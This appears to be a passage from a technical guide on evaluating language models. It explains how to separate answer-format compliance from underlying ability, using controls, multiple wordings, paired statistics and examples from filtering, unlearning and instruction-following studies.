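The rule also removed questions that measure knowledge. Strong filtering lowered accuracy by 24 points on the 405 shortcut questions and by 8.5 points on the robust ones. Perhaps a model needs some knowledge of biology to see which option is the odd one out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that accuracy from the options alone isn't enough to show that a test is flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and they infer a question that doesn't match the real one. A model that infers the real question has arguably answered it as intended.

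Even models with the knowledge do badly on cloze questions, which also weakens the cloze result. Gemma-3 4B beats O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model by 9 points on the robust questions, but both score about 36% on cloze. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct falls from 64.6% to 46.3%. A chance score is less convincing evidence of ignorance when a model with the knowledge scores only 11 points higher.

Filtering out the biology might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 other multiple-choice items, which they had first screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

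Practice needs care because it can raise a model's scores even when the model has no knowledge to reveal. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors, taken from a dataset that didn't exist when the model came out. Its accuracy also rose on questions it hadn't practised. They attribute this gain to accidental patterns in the data, but it could easily be mistaken for hidden knowledge.

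### What later studies found

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, repeated the filtering experiment with ordinary medical knowledge, removing individual tokens as well as whole documents. Before the lettered tests, they trained their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions. This raised accuracy on similar unseen questions from 23% to 66%. The filtered models could therefore answer with letters, but they still scored around chance on two medical exams. They showed no noticeable loss on other subjects, and cloze scoring gave similar results.

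With token filtering, answers to open medical questions were also about a tenth as likely to be correct, while ordinary instruction-following barely declined. This is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than the biology results, because the results were consistent across all three question formats. The models may have scored no better than chance on lettered questions because they were too small to exploit the answer options well.

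*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes O'Brien and colleagues' separate claim that filtering makes the knowledge slow to recover. That dispute doesn't affect the scores of the models as released.

Newer work on unlearning supports the finding that results depend on the form of the question. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models seemed to forget more on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in questions about the same kind of claim. They also made far fewer errors on questions worded differently from those used for unlearning.

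*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested unlearning on harmless facts such as capital cities. In eight runs, applying RMU to a late layer of two Qwen3 models lowered accuracy to between 47% and 60% when the researchers ranked possible answers as completions. When they instead asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate and took the one with the most probable "yes", that choice was correct every time. Scoring answer text can therefore also miss knowledge that a model still has. The edits damaged other abilities beyond the limits the researchers had set, so they weren't successful unlearning by any measure.

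Their other result is less clear. Two models trained to refuse geography questions refused all 159, but picked the right answer 90.8% of the time from candidate lists that included it. Across all 159 facts, they picked the right answer 83.7% of the time. However, a weaker model had written the lists, and the answer it proposed most often was right for 85.2% of the same facts, so the lists may explain much of the refusing models' accuracy.

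### Which scores support which conclusion

An evaluator needs at least three scores from both before and after the change: one for lettered questions on the target topic, one for answer text on the same topic, and one for lettered questions on unrelated topics. If the change was to filter the training data, the "before" scores come from an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data.

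| Lettered, target topic | Answer text, target topic | Lettered, unrelated topics | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | Falls | The knowledge remains, and the model has lost the lettered format. |
| Falls | Holds | Holds | The knowledge remains, and the model answers lettered questions differently on this topic. |
| Falls | Falls | Holds | The knowledge is missing, or the model can't reach it in either form. |
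| Falls | Falls | Falls | The model is damaged in general, and the scores say little about the target topic. |
| Stays above chance | Falls to chance | Holds | The options contain clues, or the model has knowledge that answer text doesn't pick up. |

Rathi and Radford's medical results fit the third row of the table, and O'Brien and colleagues' biology results fit the last. It works only if the original model scored well above chance in every form, since a score that starts near 25% has no room to fall.

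The third row doesn't separate missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge, so Proud and Fram's yes-or-no questions are a useful addition. A refusal doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge either. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that correct lettered answers on WMDP don't predict whether a model will refuse open questions, so refusal and missing knowledge need separate tests.

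For unlearned models, the last row has another explanation. Researchers usually try to remove what a model learned from a particular collection of texts, but *SHRED* (2026) found that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside that collection. A model could forget all those texts and still answer such questions.

A model that scores at chance may still know some of the answers. The strongly filtered model's cloze score of 24.4% on 1,076 questions has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so its true accuracy could be as high as 27.0%. At that accuracy, if the model guessed randomly whenever it didn't know the answer, it would know about 2.7% of the answers, or 29 of them. The limit would be higher if the model picked wrong options more often than random guessing would, and the average score doesn't identify which answers the model might know.

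## Building a test that separates format from ability

An evaluator who designs a test from scratch can measure format compliance directly, instead of trying to infer it from a finished score. The design takes seven steps:

1. State the ability and what it excludes. "Recalls basic facts about countries without searching" is specific enough to test, while "has knowledge" is not.
2. List what else a model must do to earn a point, such as recognising the question, matching an option to its letter, finishing within the length limit and putting the answer where the scorer looks.
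3. Choose forms that every model has met in training, or give all the models the same practice first.
4. Ask for the same content in several forms. If a program generates the questions, include templates the models haven't seen.
5. Add controls that require the format but not the ability.
6. Fix the scoring rule before seeing any results, including what happens to unreadable replies. A second extractor can then check the first.
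7. Report ability and format compliance as separate scores.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends defining the ability first and measuring its components separately. Bean and colleagues suggest testing format skills on their own and allowing retries. Retries are useful because a model that produces valid JSON on its second attempt has a smaller formatting problem than one that never does.

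Asking the same questions in a different format can overturn a result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first concluded that fine-tuning had lowered its models' scores on commonsense questions by 3.0 points, because all 12 fine-tuned versions scored lower. When it asked the same 300 questions again and allowed only a letter as the reply, the fine-tuned models led by 1.7 points, and the paper withdrew the claim. But the letter-only prompt didn't work for logic questions, where the base model scored 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, so the format has to suit each ability being tested.

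Changing the answer format can also rule it out as the cause of a failure. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) estimated how many items models could count before they started to fail. Writing the count in words instead of digits made no consistent difference across seven model configurations. One Gemma 4 model's count was exactly ten too low in 11 of its 49 wrong answers with digits and 14 of its 42 with words, so this mistake must arise before the model writes the number.

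Prompts for different formats often differ in more than the format. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the plain prompt had 82 characters and the JSON prompt had 1,774, because the JSON prompt also asked the model to restate the problem, list the known values and verify each step. The study also included a 1,280-character prose prompt that asked for the same content without any format. Comparing the prose prompt with the plain one shows the effect of the extra instructions, and comparing the JSON prompt with the prose one shows the effect of the format.

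The International Network's guide requires identical scoring for every model but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to measure the best each model can do. It also recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) set a limit in advance on how far the answer rates with and without reasoning could differ, which is a useful check when comparing two conditions. The largest gap was 1.9 points, on AIME, where the reasoning condition reached the length limit more often.

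### An example with 200 facts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many of 200 facts about countries a model can recall. The evaluator asks for each fact in three forms: an open question for which any clear answer is accepted, the same question but with the answer required in JSON, and a multiple-choice question with four lettered options.

Each form has a control that supplies the answer. For JSON, the control might read: "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Give the capital of Mongolia as a JSON object with the key 'answer'." The control for the lettered form states the fact before the question and options, like the questions about the colour of corn that Wiegreffe and colleagues used. These are invented results:

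| Form | Task | Control | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, any clear answer | 69% | 99% | 70% |
| Open question, JSON required | 50% | 70% | 71% |
| Lettered question | 79% | 100% | 72% |

The correction for the two open forms is

estimated ability = task score ÷ control score

so the JSON estimate is 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or 71%. The lettered estimate needs a correction for guessing instead, which gives (79 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 72%. Since all three estimates are close, the low JSON score probably comes from the format. If the lettered estimate had been 90%, the evaluator would have had reason to suspect clues in the options.

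Dividing by the control score assumes that format failures are as common in the task as in the control, and that they don't depend on difficulty. Without the second assumption, the evaluator can report only the worst-case range, here 50% to 80%.

Sampling error adds to this. With 200 facts, the 71% has a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 83% if the errors in the task and control scores are independent. Using the same facts for both will probably narrow the interval.

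Asking the failed questions again in a simpler format is a better way to find out whether the model could answer them. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation* (2026) did this with deliberately damaged models. One of its templates required two copies of the answer. Models that failed with that template still answered correctly in a median of 69% of cases when asked for the answer alone.

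The correction can't help when a model almost never produces the required format. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the base version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200, although spot checks found correct reasoning. Most tasks required a final line beginning "ANSWER:", which the model didn't reliably write. If the control score were also zero, the estimate would be zero divided by zero. The researchers had a language model extract the answers instead.

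### Hard questions and long reasoning

In the control, the model gives a short reply containing an answer it already has. A hard question, however, may require hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and the model can reach the length limit or lose track of the instruction before it answers. Format failures then become more common as questions get harder.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, 2026) measured how often models failed to give a readable answer at each of the five difficulty levels in MATH. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to do so in 3.3% to 8.1% of replies at the first four levels and in 18.1% at the fifth. The rate for the 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 12.9% at the first level to 20.2% at the fifth. Replies grew longer with difficulty and were limited to 768 tokens, so a higher limit might have prevented some of the failures.

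An invented test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions shows what this does to the correction:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can solve | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Replies in the required form | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Score | 85.5% | 18% | 51.75% |

If the short control has a success rate of 95%, the corrected estimate is 54%, which is below the true 65%. Dividing instead by the 70% of task replies in the required form gives 74%, which is too high because the format failures fall mostly on questions the model can't solve. Correcting the easy and hard questions separately gives 90% and 40%, which average to 65%. This works only if difficulty doesn't affect format within each group.

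A more realistic control starts from the model's own reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) took a finished piece of reasoning, appended "Therefore, the final numerical answer (digits only) is" and restricted the model to writing a number, so the control includes any difficulty the reasoning caused. But the added sentence is a new request, as the paper acknowledges, so the model may settle on an answer it hadn't reached before.

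A format request can also make the answers themselves worse, as *The Format Tax* found. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, gave 23 reasoning models 420 mathematics problems with added requirements, such as using no commas or ending with a particular phrase. The best model met all the requirements in 50.7% of its replies. Models complied most often on GSM8K, the easiest set, and much less often on the AIME competition problems. The requirements lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 51.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but only from 72.6% to 70.0% for Qwen3-32B. Dividing by a control score doesn't correct for answers that the requirement made wrong, so the evaluator needs a version of the task without the requirement to measure that loss.

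Unreadable replies are often too rare to need much correction. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports rates of unreadable replies below 0.1% on GSM8K and close to zero in most other settings. The exception was a Tülu 3 model on competition problems when its reasoning was short. An evaluator should therefore check this rate at each level of difficulty before correcting for it.

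### Many wordings of one question

So far, each of the 200 facts has only one wording in each form, and another wording might have given different answers. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits Sclar and colleagues (2023) with showing that models react to formatting changes that leave the meaning intact, and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) with proposing to test many paraphrases and summarise the results differently for different uses. Later work usually reported a model's best, worst or average score across wordings.

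Faghih and colleagues instead look at the results for each question. They call the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly the question's accessibility, and the spread of these shares across a benchmark the model's accessibility profile. They build the wordings like this:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites a question with a different structure or tone, for example by reordering its clauses or making it more formal.
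2. A program discards rewrites that share more than 80% of their words with the original.
3. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini check that the meaning is the same. Human annotators agreed with this check on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs.
4. Every tested model answers every remaining wording, with the same instructions and scoring throughout.

If *A* is a question's accessibility, the chances of success with *k* independently chosen wordings are

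at least one right = 1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*

all right = *A*^*k*

Averaging these over all the questions gives two scores, Access@*k* and Reliable@*k*. They can be far apart for models with the same average, as two invented models show:

| | Average | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E: right on every wording of 60% of questions, wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model F: right on 60% of the wordings of every question | 60% | 99% | 8% |

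Model F is better if software can recognise a correct answer and retry with another wording after a failure. Model E is much better if nobody checks the answers and users expect the same question to get the same result.

Real models show milder versions of this contrast. Faghih and colleagues tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question. Among 118 pairs of models with averages within two points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 53% of cases. Most of these reversals were small, and only 11 had gaps above two points on both metrics. The largest was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 but 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

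The median share of questions that a model answered correctly in some wordings but not in others was 37% on MMLU and 55% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Random variation doesn't explain most of this inconsistency. On TruthfulQA, two replies by Qwen3-8B to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

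A model's result on the original wording can also be misleading for individual questions, which matters to an evaluator who studies mistakes one by one. For a median of 11.3% of MMLU questions, a model's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most of the other wordings.

Faghih and colleagues kept the answer instructions and scoring fixed, so their profiles don't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones. For example, turning on reasoning in Qwen3 models lowered average MMLU accuracy by 3.0 points but lowered the share of questions answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points. A program extracted the MMLU answers, so part of that drop may come from answers it failed to extract. Adding the format-only control to each wording would help show whether it does.

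The wordings also come from a language model, not real users, and the tested model would probably fail some questions it seems to answer reliably if it were given more wordings. But a simple version of the method needn't take more computation than an ordinary test. Using two wordings for half the questions estimated the average about as precisely as a normal run, except on the small MATH-500 set.

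### Comparing models on the same questions

Suppose one model recalls 120 of the 200 facts (60%) and another recalls 132 (66%). If the evaluator treats these as results from separate tests, the six-point difference has a standard error of 4.8 points, so chance could easily explain it.

But both models answered the same questions. Say that 116 facts are right for both, 64 are wrong for both, 4 are right only for the first model and 16 only for the second. A paired comparison looks at the difference on each question, which is zero for 180 of them. Its standard error is

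√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2 × *r* × *s*₁ × *s*₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and *r* is the correlation between the models' results. Here *r* is 0.79 and the standard error falls to 2.2 points, so the six-point lead is statistically significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free", because it requires no further questions. The same method can compare two forms of a question for one model, by counting the facts it gets right only in the open form and only in JSON.

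Asking for each fact in three forms produces 600 replies, but like questions from one template, they aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, when it estimates uncertainty. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

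Uncertainty comes both from the choice of questions and from variation in the model's replies to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation in replies is typically the larger source in paired comparisons. Averaging several replies to each question can therefore make a comparison much more precise, but only adding new questions reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

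### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

An evaluator who uses existing benchmarks also has to choose ones that can distinguish between the models. The signal-to-noise ratio that Heineman and colleagues used to compare accuracy with bits per byte can guide this choice. Across the benchmarks they tested, the ranking of small models was more likely to hold for larger ones when the ratio for small models was higher (a correlation of 0.79). Neither the signal (the spread of scores) nor the noise predicted this well alone.

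Larger tests weren't always better. A set of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than all 57, and small models' rankings on it matched the larger models' rankings 2.6 percentage points more often. A low ratio also seems to indicate faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging a model's scores over its last few saved versions, instead of using only the final one, also reduces noise.

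A high ratio doesn't show that a benchmark measures the intended ability. If some models put their answers in a box and others don't, an extractor that reads only boxed answers will produce widely spread and very stable scores, and so a high ratio, even if the models are equally good at mathematics. Evaluators should therefore check the format controls first and use the ratio to choose among the benchmarks that pass.

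### Format following as a skill of its own

A score corrected for format leaves out instruction following, which users also need. For a company whose software reads JSON, the uncorrected score is the right one, because the model in the example gives it a usable correct answer in only 50% of cases, even though the model recalls 71% of the facts. The corrected score is more useful for deciding whether to fix the prompt, train the model to use the format or look for a more knowledgeable model.

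The format-only control measures compliance with a single format. Other tests cover many more. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, combined writing tasks, such as a marketing email about a smartphone, with 1 to 20 requirements from a list of 21. They scored each requirement separately, using programs for most of the formal ones and a language model for those that need judgment. These are some of the compliance rates in per cent:

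| Requirement | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in JSON | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| End with a special marker | 98 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep paragraphs short | 88 | 87 | 64 | 82 |
| Use lists with dashes | 99 | 7 | 42 | 66 |

An average over all the requirements would hide the differences in the last row. A model's JSON score is evidently a poor predictor of how it handles other formats. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed requirements near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

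*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models can depart from their own formatting habits. A model can easily follow an instruction to avoid bullet points if it wouldn't have used them anyway. The study therefore recorded how each model answered 910 questions without formatting instructions, then added three requirements at a time to create 5,000 test prompts.

One score is the share of replies that meet all three requirements. The other covers only requirements that conflict with the model's original reply. The model succeeds on one of these only if it follows that requirement in every version of the question that includes it. This second score averages the success rates for single requirements, pairs and groups of three.

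| Model | All three requirements met (%) | Habits corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.5 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 42.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is slightly ahead of Qwen3.6-27B on the first score and behind it on the second. This comparison is approximate because the second score requires different things of models with different habits. One reply per question may also not show what a model usually does.

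The percentages would be higher on ordinary instructions, because Gao and colleagues removed the ones that models followed most easily. Compliance also depends on the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B's first score rose from 52.8% to 65.2% when the prompt included a general reminder to list the requirements, plan the reply and check it. ReFormBench doesn't check whether the content of a reply is good, so an evaluator also needs a separate ability score.

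### Running the design with olmo-eval

Testing several forms, controls and wordings by hand requires a lot of repeated code, and small differences between copies can affect the results. The Allen Institute for AI's evaluation software, *olmo-eval* (2026), keeps the parts of a test separate. A task definition names the data, the formatter that writes the prompt, and the scorer that marks the reply. Variants can then change a setting, such as the number of solved examples, without copying the benchmark.

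For the 200 facts, an evaluator could store the questions once, define a variant for each form and use the same scorer for every model, but would still have to write the controls and alternative wordings. A separate component, called a harness, sets how the model runs and whether it can use tools, so the evaluator can test the same facts with and without a search tool while keeping the scoring the same.

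The software records each run's settings along with its results and compares two models question by question. It also reports the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference a test can reliably distinguish from noise. By a common convention, this is about 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For the paired comparison of 200 facts, it is about 6 points. Detecting a 3-point difference between similar models would take roughly 850 facts.
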